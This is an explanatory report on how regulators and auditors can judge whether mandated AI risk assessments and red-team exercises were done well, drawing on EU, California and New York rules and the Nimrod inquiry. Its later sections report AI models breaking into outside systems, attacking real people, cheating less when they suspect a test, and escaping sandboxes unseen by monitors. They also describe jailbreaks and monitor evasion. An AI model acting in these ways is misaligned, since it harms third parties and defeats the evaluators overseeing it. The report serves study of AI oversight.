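# Judging whether mandated AI risk assessments were done well rather than merely done

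## What do AI risk-assessment rules require, and what does "done well" mean?

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to find out what serious harm a model could cause and whether its safeguards are good enough. For general-purpose models (those that can write, program, answer questions and operate other software), the assessment usually includes tests of dangerous abilities and red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave. It ends in a written judgement about whether the developer should release the model. Developers at first did this voluntarily, but the European Union, California and New York have since written parts of it into law.

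Most of the duties these laws impose are procedural, meaning that they require a process, such as a risk assessment, without fixing its result. A substantive duty requires a particular result or sets a limit, such as a cap on emissions from a factory chimney. An inspector can check compliance with the cap using an instrument, but checking a process requires someone to judge whether the people who carried it out were competent.

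Lawmakers have a decent reason to prefer procedural rules rather than a fixed limit, because no agreed test score marks the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Tests also go out of date quickly, and developers know far more about their models than any ministry does. A duty to assess uses that knowledge and lets methods improve without a new statute. However, a company may get by with box-ticking, completing the required steps without seriously examining the risks.

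A verifier (whoever checks the process from outside the team that carried it out, be it a regulator, an auditor, a contracted evaluator or an international inspector) can therefore check an assessment at four levels:

- existence: was it done?
- conformity: does it have the required parts?
- quality: was it competent, and does the evidence support the conclusion?
- correctness: was the conclusion true?

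The wording of each law settles how far up this list a verifier has legal ground to go.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* places four duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, whose failures or misuse could do damage across the Union. Providers must evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

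Most of the article's verbs (perform, document, keep track of, report) concern whether the work was done. "Standardised protocols" concerns whether it followed a standard. Few of the terms concern quality. Evaluation tools must reflect "the state of the art", and cybersecurity must be "adequate". "Mitigate" suggests a substantive duty, but the article does not state how much risk may remain afterwards, so a verifier has no numerical limit to enforce.

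Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, providers may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Those who do not must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of complying, which the Commission assesses.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, simplified parts of the Act, which was adopted in 2024. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

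### The Code of Practice

The details are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as independent experts (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. It lists xAI as signing only the safety chapter, and does not list Meta. Signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, but under the Code's opening objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

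A signatory first writes a Framework, its standing policy for managing systemic risk. Before each release it works through four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards and start again if they are not. It then sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report. This is the EU's name for a risk report, a developer's written assessment of the risks of its models. The chapter mixes words of very different kinds:

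| Part of the Code | Goes to existence or conformity | Goes to quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | In place two weeks before release; unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days; review every 12 months | "State-of-the-art"; "appropriate" risk tiers; a review of the Framework's own adequacy |
| Model evaluations | Some open-ended testing; evaluators with, for example, a PhD or three years' relevant experience | "High scientific and technical rigour"; state-of-the-art efforts to bring out the model's full abilities |
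| Model Report | With the AI Office by release; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | A "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin "appropriate" to the risk |
| External evaluation | An evaluator with no financial dependence on the developer, or a stated ground for having none | "Adequately qualified" evaluators with "adequate" access, information and time |
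| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, by type of harm; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | A root cause analysis; detail "appropriate" to the severity |

A verifier could apply at least some of the standards in the right-hand column. The glossary breaks "high scientific and technical rigour" into three parts. Internal validity means that results are accurate within the test setting, and ways to show it include large enough samples and repeated runs. External validity means that results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that others can get the same results from the same materials. "Appropriate" is harder to apply. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the verifier must still judge what is suitable and necessary.

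In several places, the Code uses countable proxies for quality. Evaluators need enough time to do competent work, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most cases. They also need expertise, for which the Code lists indicative qualifications. These proxies are easier for a regulator to check, but each moves a requirement from the third level to the second, and a well-qualified team can still spend 20 days on a bad test.

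Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to hold it back, restrict it or recall it. This commitment seems substantive, but each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable". The signatory must justify its risk tiers, which have to be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Whether the signatory has set a sensible limit is again a question of quality.

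A signatory may also go without external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the lack of external evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how much interpretation such wording needs. It is a legal analysis of just one of the ten commitments, the one on who inside a company answers for risk, and it includes a detailed checklist for providers. Checklists help with conformity but are less useful for the part of that commitment that asks for a "healthy risk culture".

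The AI Office is responsible for checking all this. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can request documents, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Office can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

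### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to specified topics, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, mitigations, the use of third parties and cybersecurity. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

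Almost all of these requirements concern existence and conformity. The developer has to describe its approach, and an honest description of a weak approach would still comply. The act mentions the adequacy of mitigations, but only requires the developer to describe how that adequacy is reviewed. Two provisions are stricter. A developer has to follow its own published framework, which makes its promises enforceable. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. "Reasonable" is probably the nearest thing in the act to a quality standard, since a prosecutor could argue that no competent team would have believed the claim. The act requires no outside audit. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

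New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a substantive duty, though a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's, requiring a published framework and transparency reports, so the sorting of words above largely applies here too. The differences are in reporting and enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier text. The amended act takes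 effect on 1 January 2027.

Of the three regimes, only the European one has both explicit quality standards for testing and a regulator that can inspect and test the model.

### How EU enforcement began

For a year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office was responsible for supervision but could not compel compliance. It held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. It still uses these dialogues first and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also introduced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser who will support model testing, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

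The timing was awkward for the industry because in July OpenAI had acknowledged that its models broke into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic had acknowledged that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered protection against theft of the model by humans or AI, the access developers give external evaluators, their handling of outside safety recommendations, and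 their monitoring of use after release. Not every provider got these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright, while The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story, gives the same figure for requests on safety and copyright together. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

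Going by Virkkunen's description, these questions mostly ask whether measures exist and what they consist of. The one about outside recommendations comes closest to addressing quality, since an honest answer would show whether criticism changes anything. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that a later round went further. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. The same newsletter covers an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. That seems right as a description of the paperwork, but the legal power to check the declarations already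 exists, so the letter's complaint is really about staff and tools.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted some doubt about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. So no formal case under Article 55 has yet tested the terms "state of the art" and "adequate".

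### One assessment at four levels

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, wants to release a model but worries that it could help somebody grow a dangerous virus. Larkfield tests the model with 300 questions about what goes wrong in laboratory work. In its Framework, it sets the danger threshold at 75 percent correct and allows a safety margin of ten points, so it will release any model that scores 65 percent or less. The model scores 52 percent, and Larkfield concludes in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable.

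The verifier can confirm in a morning that Larkfield's assessment exists. The report predates the release, the test logs are there, and the external evaluator confirms having taken part. Checking the assessment against the Code takes perhaps a week, and Larkfield passes because it has measurable tiers, a safety margin, a written justification and five random samples from the test.

The verifier then reads the five samples and finds that the model declined to answer in two of them. The AI Office is entitled to ask for more samples, and the full set shows 156 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 108 refusals, which Larkfield scored as wrong. The model got 81 percent of the 192 questions it attempted right. That figure may overstate its ability, because the refused questions may have been harder than the rest. But people who want to misuse a model work hard to get around its refusals, and Samwald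 and colleagues mention refusals as a cause of artificially low estimates of ability. Larkfield should have tested a version of the model that does not refuse. The assessment includes every required part and its numbers are accurate, but it fails on quality because its evidence does not support its conclusion.

The conclusion may still have been true. Perhaps the people who would try this lack manual skills that no written answer can teach, so the model makes no difference to them. In that case the risk was acceptable, and Larkfield reached the right conclusion by luck.

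The reverse also happens. A second invented developer, Marrick, tests a version of its model that never refuses, varies the prompts and tools, has an outside team repeat the work, and gets about 50 percent each time. It releases the model. Five months later hobbyists publish a program that lets the model check its own answers against a laboratory database, and the score jumps to 83. The ability was there on the day of release, so Marrick's conclusion was false, but it followed from the best evidence that a competent team could have gathered. (Under the Code Marrick must now update its Model Report, because its justification no longer holds.)

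Counting how often a developer's conclusions turn out true is no substitute for the third level, because when dangerous models are rare, the count can favor a developer that checks nothing. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a developer that approves all of them without looking is right 950 times. A careful developer that catches 40 of the 50, but wrongly holds back one safe model in ten, is right 895 times (40 dangerous models stopped and 855 safe ones released). The careful developer has the worse record even though it lets through 10 dangerous models instead of 50. A verifier also cannot wait for the count, since any harm may come years after the release decision. Quality therefore has to be judged on the evidence that the team had, or could have had, when it decided.

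## What separates a sound AI risk assessment or red-team exercise from an empty one?

Unlike an empty assessment, which would reach the same conclusion about almost any model, a sound one would have come out differently if the model had been dangerous. A team can lose that sensitivity at any stage, from choosing which harms to look at to deciding what to do about the results, and a good test does not make up for choosing the wrong harms.

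### Scope and threat model

The scope sets out which harms, model versions and uses the team will examine. In an empty assessment, it includes only what the team already has tests for. A good scope covers the version that customers will get and gives reasons for anything it leaves out. It also covers use inside the company, where staff may give a new model access to code and computers well before anyone outside sees it.

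*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and only three scored above 10 percent for explaining what they had excluded. None committed to a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list. Cohere did give a reason for excluding models that act or copy themselves without human control, saying that research on those risks is immature. That reason is weak, because a poorly studied risk can still be large, but publishing it lets critics challenge it.

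Companies' internal use of their own models gets even less attention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, reports that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and that the testing finished only after staff had already used the model broadly for a period.

A threat model describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and which of those steps the AI model would make easier. Larkfield, the invented developer, worried about its model helping somebody grow a virus. A good threat model for Larkfield would name a kind of person (say, a biology graduate with no laboratory team), list the points where such people now get stuck, and identify those where a chatbot's answers would help. "Bad actors could misuse the model for biology" is an empty threat model because no test result would count against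 it. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. No company published estimates of how likely or how severe its scenarios were.

### Choosing tests and drawing out the model's full ability

The tests should measure the steps that the threat model picks out, and they should be hard enough to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example of how much the format matters. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer to each question. It scored 59 percent, exactly the same as the older o1, so the test showed no progress. SecureBio, the organisation that wrote the test, later ran a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44 percent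 and o1 scored 35. The easier version had probably hit its ceiling. (SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so this was not negligence.)

A score also needs a useful comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, which makes the results look much more worrying. The most direct comparison is a human uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship model it assessed.

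Elicitation is the effort a team makes to draw out everything a model can do. An empty assessment runs the model once on its default settings. A good team removes refusals, which Larkfield failed to do, gives the model tools and plenty of computing time, tries different prompts, and may train it further on the task. It also allows repeated attempts. A model that solves a problem only 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and that is the relevant number if the person misusing the model can recognise a right answer. An appendix to the EU Code of Practice gives evaluators a useful minimum, which is to match the elicitation that the misusers in the risk scenario could manage.

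### Thresholds, uncertainty and the release decision

A good assessment fixes and dates its thresholds before testing, because a team that already knows the score can set a threshold just above it. It also states what result would overturn its conclusion. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for such "falsification" conditions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that none included these conditions.

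Many thresholds are too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed them. All 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. xAI's case is worse because its draft framework contained specific thresholds, which the final version, published in August 2025, left out. Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cyberattack ability when it came out that July. There may be an innocent explanation, but when a company does not explain such a change, outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting its thresholds or backing away from them.

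Uncertainty comes partly from the size of the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. On a test that short, a score of 60 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 17 points either way. If Larkfield had used 33 questions, it could not have told whether a model that scored 60 was below its release limit of 65. A longer test shrinks this margin but doesn't correct for poor elicitation or badly chosen questions, so good assessors treat these as separate sources of doubt and widen the safety margin to allow for them. An empty assessment reports a single number, or a margin that covers only sampling error.

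Finally, the results have to reach someone who can delay the release while a delay is still realistic. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how much time was allowed to interpret the results before release, and to describe notable disagreements about them. An assessment that arrives after the company has announced a launch date is mostly for show. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind has not made clear who can stop a release.

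Even when someone has clear authority to decide, the decision may not follow from the evidence. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Under such a rule, two identical assessments can lead to opposite decisions because another company acted differently. The companies do have a reason for it, since one that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival.

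### Red-teaming

The quality of a red-team exercise depends on things that a list of its findings may not show.

| | Sound exercise | Empty exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Testers who have broken similar systems, working with specialists in the harm | Volunteers who type in obvious requests |
| Time | Weeks, ending when new lines of attack stop paying off | A day or two before launch |
| Access | Versions with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning, details of the filters | The public chat window |
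| Coverage | Every route in the threat model, including long conversations, uploaded files, tools and other languages | Single messages in English |
| Follow-up | The developer fixes the cause, and testers attack again with new variations | The developer blocks the exact prompts that worked |

A red team's failure to find a flaw means little unless the team had enough time and skill to find one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own red team. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time this team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The team still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. A one-hour exercise would have found the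 jailbreak in the older model but missed the one in the newer model. Readers therefore need to know how long the testers worked and how experienced they were to interpret the result.

What testers can learn also depends on their access. If they can switch off the outer filters, they can find out whether the model itself would help an attacker, which matters if somebody later gets past the filters. With only the public chat window, they can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request, and they may spend most of their time learning how the filters work.

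Suppose one of Larkfield's testers finds that the model answers forbidden virology questions in Welsh. Larkfield could follow up by blocking Welsh virology questions and closing the ticket. If it did the job properly, it would ask why the safeguard missed them, find that the safeguard's training examples were nearly all in English, add examples in many other languages, and have the testers try again with Basque, misspellings and code. It would also revisit its threat model, which had assumed that the safeguard worked. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to feed red-team findings back into risk models, and no company scored above 10 percent.

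### What 100 clean trials show

Suppose that testers make 100 attempts to get a harmful answer and the safeguard holds every time. Let p be the rate at which the safeguard really fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

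If a safeguard passes all 100 trials in a test, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 percent. A safeguard that fails 3 percent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of passing this test, and it would give about 300 harmful answers to every 10,000 similar requests. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in the 100 trials raises the bound to about 4.7 percent.

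Independence is a strong assumption. If the 100 trials are ten prompts, each in ten slightly different wordings, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials. The bound for ten trials is about 26 percent (3/n is only rough when n is small).

The formula also assumes that requests in real use resemble the ones in the test, but an adaptive attacker deliberately sends different ones. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets through. A tester who draws 100 prompts at random will see no failures 99 percent of the time. An attacker with a script that tries 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and probably needs far fewer tries, because the attacker can learn from near misses. Once the attacker posts the working prompt online, the failure rate for everybody who copies it may be close to 100 percent. The safeguard's failure rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try,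 so there is no single rate for a random sample to estimate. Automated monitors have the same problem. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI study in which one monitor missed at most 0.5 percent of harmful actions under standard attacks but up to 23 percent under optimised ones.

So how long skilled attackers take to get past the safeguards is usually more informative than the percentage of prompts blocked. The 3/n bound is still useful for accidental failures, where nobody is searching for the weak spot, and for showing that a short run of successes isn't proof of safety.

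### When the model recognises the test

A team can get all of this right and still learn little if the model behaves differently under test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether the model cheats or sabotages work when it has the chance. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, even 3,000 clean trials put a bound only on how often it misbehaves when it is suspicious.

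AISI now sees this often. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that several of the properties overseers rely on to catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

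A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how far to discount a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during audits of its behaviour and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell in which direction the audit results are off.

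Small experiments can measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 percent to 53. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If these rates hold, a team testing Fable 5.2 with such a line in the environment would expect about 3 cases of cheating in 40 runs instead of about 14.

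Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and correct and false descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour, which revealed part of the test's purpose. A good assessment would therefore run the same test with and without such cues, compare the results with real use where possible, and report the gap.

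Reading the model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. ifeng Tech reports that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. A model that can reason this much without writing it down may also notice a test and not mention it.

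AISI's sandbox results show how the choice of denominator can make a model look safer. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts escaped without triggering an alert, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. AISI excluded the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Including them would have lowered the figure to about 16 percent and made the monitor look almost as effective as it was with earlier models.

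In a sound assessment, bad behaviour counts even if the model thought it was being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through tampered software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In an empty assessment, evaluators would dismiss the failure because the model "knew it was a test" but still accept clean results from the same test.

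### What a score for a document measures

Most published scores of AI risk assessments are based on documents, because outsiders can get them. McCaslin and colleagues' standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to the threat, test construction, elicitation, performance, comparison points and interpretation. One test in OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. There were seven criteria that no report met, including full details of elicitation and a sample question. Without the elicitation details, readers don't know how hard the team tried, so they can't interpret a low score. But the standard covers only the reporting and not the tests themselves, as McCaslin and colleagues state, so a developer could earn full marks for a perfect description of a useless test.

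Stelling and colleagues' overall scores rate companies' written commitments and don't show how safely any company works. A careful company that writes little would score badly. Companies get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything, and for promising an outside audit even if the auditor is incompetent. The scores run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so companies could write much stronger commitments without inventing anything new.

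Rankings also depend on which documents the assessors read. Stelling and colleagues, who read only the frameworks, put Meta (21 percent) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20 percent). AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's index assesses the work itself more directly. Its 37 indicators cover the tests companies ran as well as their promises, and its evidence includes news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. No company scored above a C+. The experts choose their own weights within each area, which lets them mark down a polished document backed by little work but also makes the grades harder to reproduce. The Institute cannot check companies' claims independently, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

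A company's practice can differ widely from its written framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues report this, but their method judges each framework as written, so a company gets the same credit for a commitment whether or not it keeps it.

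## How can a verifier test quality and not just existence?

Outsiders who have only a document can't tell how well a developer did the work behind it. A verifier with legal powers or a contract can question staff, read the test logs and rerun tests. But this access helps only if the verifier uses it. The reviewers of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, would probably have found the fatal problem if they had read the reports they signed.

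### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

Since 2002, regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

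In the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from a hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, signed off the work, and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without having read any of BAE's reports.

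The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so writing and checking the safety case became paperwork. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave added that the staff who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and that very few even knew it existed.

A reader in 2004 could have seen that a safety case with 40 percent of its hazards open was unfinished. H73 itself looks more obvious now than it was then, because the inquiry knew which hazard had killed people.

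Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have the armed forces write them in-house with front-line staff. This leaves room for outside review, because it concerns who writes the document, and the inquiry also listed independence among its four main principles. The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009).

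### Reading, tracing and asking

The easiest check is to read a risk report against a checklist, which requires only the report. A reader can find missing parts this way, such as a threshold given without a reason, but will miss bad work that the developer describes well. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

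Signatures are a particularly weak item on a checklist. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for auditors, warns that a sign-off provides little or no evidence by itself that a review was effective. The auditor has to check which differences the reviewer noticed, how they followed them up, and what they concluded. An auditor who checked this would quickly have found QinetiQ's signature inadequate.

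A verifier can go further by picking one important claim and tracing it back to the raw data. This requires the test logs, the scoring rules and a record of which model version the team tested. Tracing Larkfield's score of 52 percent to the log turns up the refusals that Larkfield scored as wrong answers. It would also reveal an arithmetic error or a test on an outdated version. *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence from the US audit regulator PCAOB, generally treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents as more reliable than copies. For an AI test, this suggests taking the log from the server instead of accepting a spreadsheet that the developer prepared.

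To find tests that a report leaves out, the verifier has to start from the computing records and check whether each run appears in the report. Suppose Larkfield ran its virology test four times and reported only the lowest score. Tracing that score back to its data wouldn't reveal the other three runs.

Interviews reveal things that nobody wrote down, for example that the team had two days instead of ten, or that a manager chose the threshold after seeing the score. The verifier needs to choose the interviewees and meet them in private. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, stand to gain from a release, or worry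 about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Anonymous surveys and whistleblower protections help with some of these problems.

Interviews also miss whatever the staff don't know, and the PCAOB does not let auditors rely on employees' answers alone to show that a control works. It's therefore better to ask questions whose answers the verifier can check. Any team can say yes to "Was the elicitation thorough?", but a team that didn't do the work will find it hard to answer "Which prompt raised the score most, and where is that run?"

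Homewood and colleagues also suggest walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows one piece of work from start to finish. A walkthrough shows how people work in practice, but only on that day, and people may be more careful when somebody is watching.

### Sampling the records

To estimate how common an error is, the verifier must draw a random sample of test records from a complete list. If the developer chooses the records, they may be the best ones.

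The EU Code of Practice requires five random samples. If a developer has scored 10 percent of its records wrongly, the chance that none of the five contains an error is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. With 50 samples, it is about half a percent. Five samples can show a reader what the test looks like, and they would usually have exposed a problem as common as Larkfield's refusals, but they are too few to catch most scoring errors.

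A random sample also gives an estimate for the whole set. If four of 50 randomly chosen records have the wrong score, about 240 out of 3,000 probably do, though the 95 percent range runs from about 70 to 580. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to extrapolate this way from items they picked out themselves, because suspicious records aren't typical of the rest. A good verifier would check both a random sample and the suspicious records, which may contain the worst errors, and keep the results separate.

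Checking a sample of records misses any fault that all the records share. For example, all 3,000 records may be accurate, but the test is still useless if it measures general knowledge of biology instead of the skills that someone trying to grow a virus lacks.

### Attacking the argument

Finding that kind of fault means testing the reasoning. The verifier breaks the safety case into steps and asks, at each one, how the evidence could be true and the conclusion false. Larkfield's argument has three steps:

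1. The model scored 52 percent, so it can answer about half of such questions.
2. It can answer about half, so it can't give much help to somebody growing a virus.
3. It can't give much help, so releasing it adds little risk.

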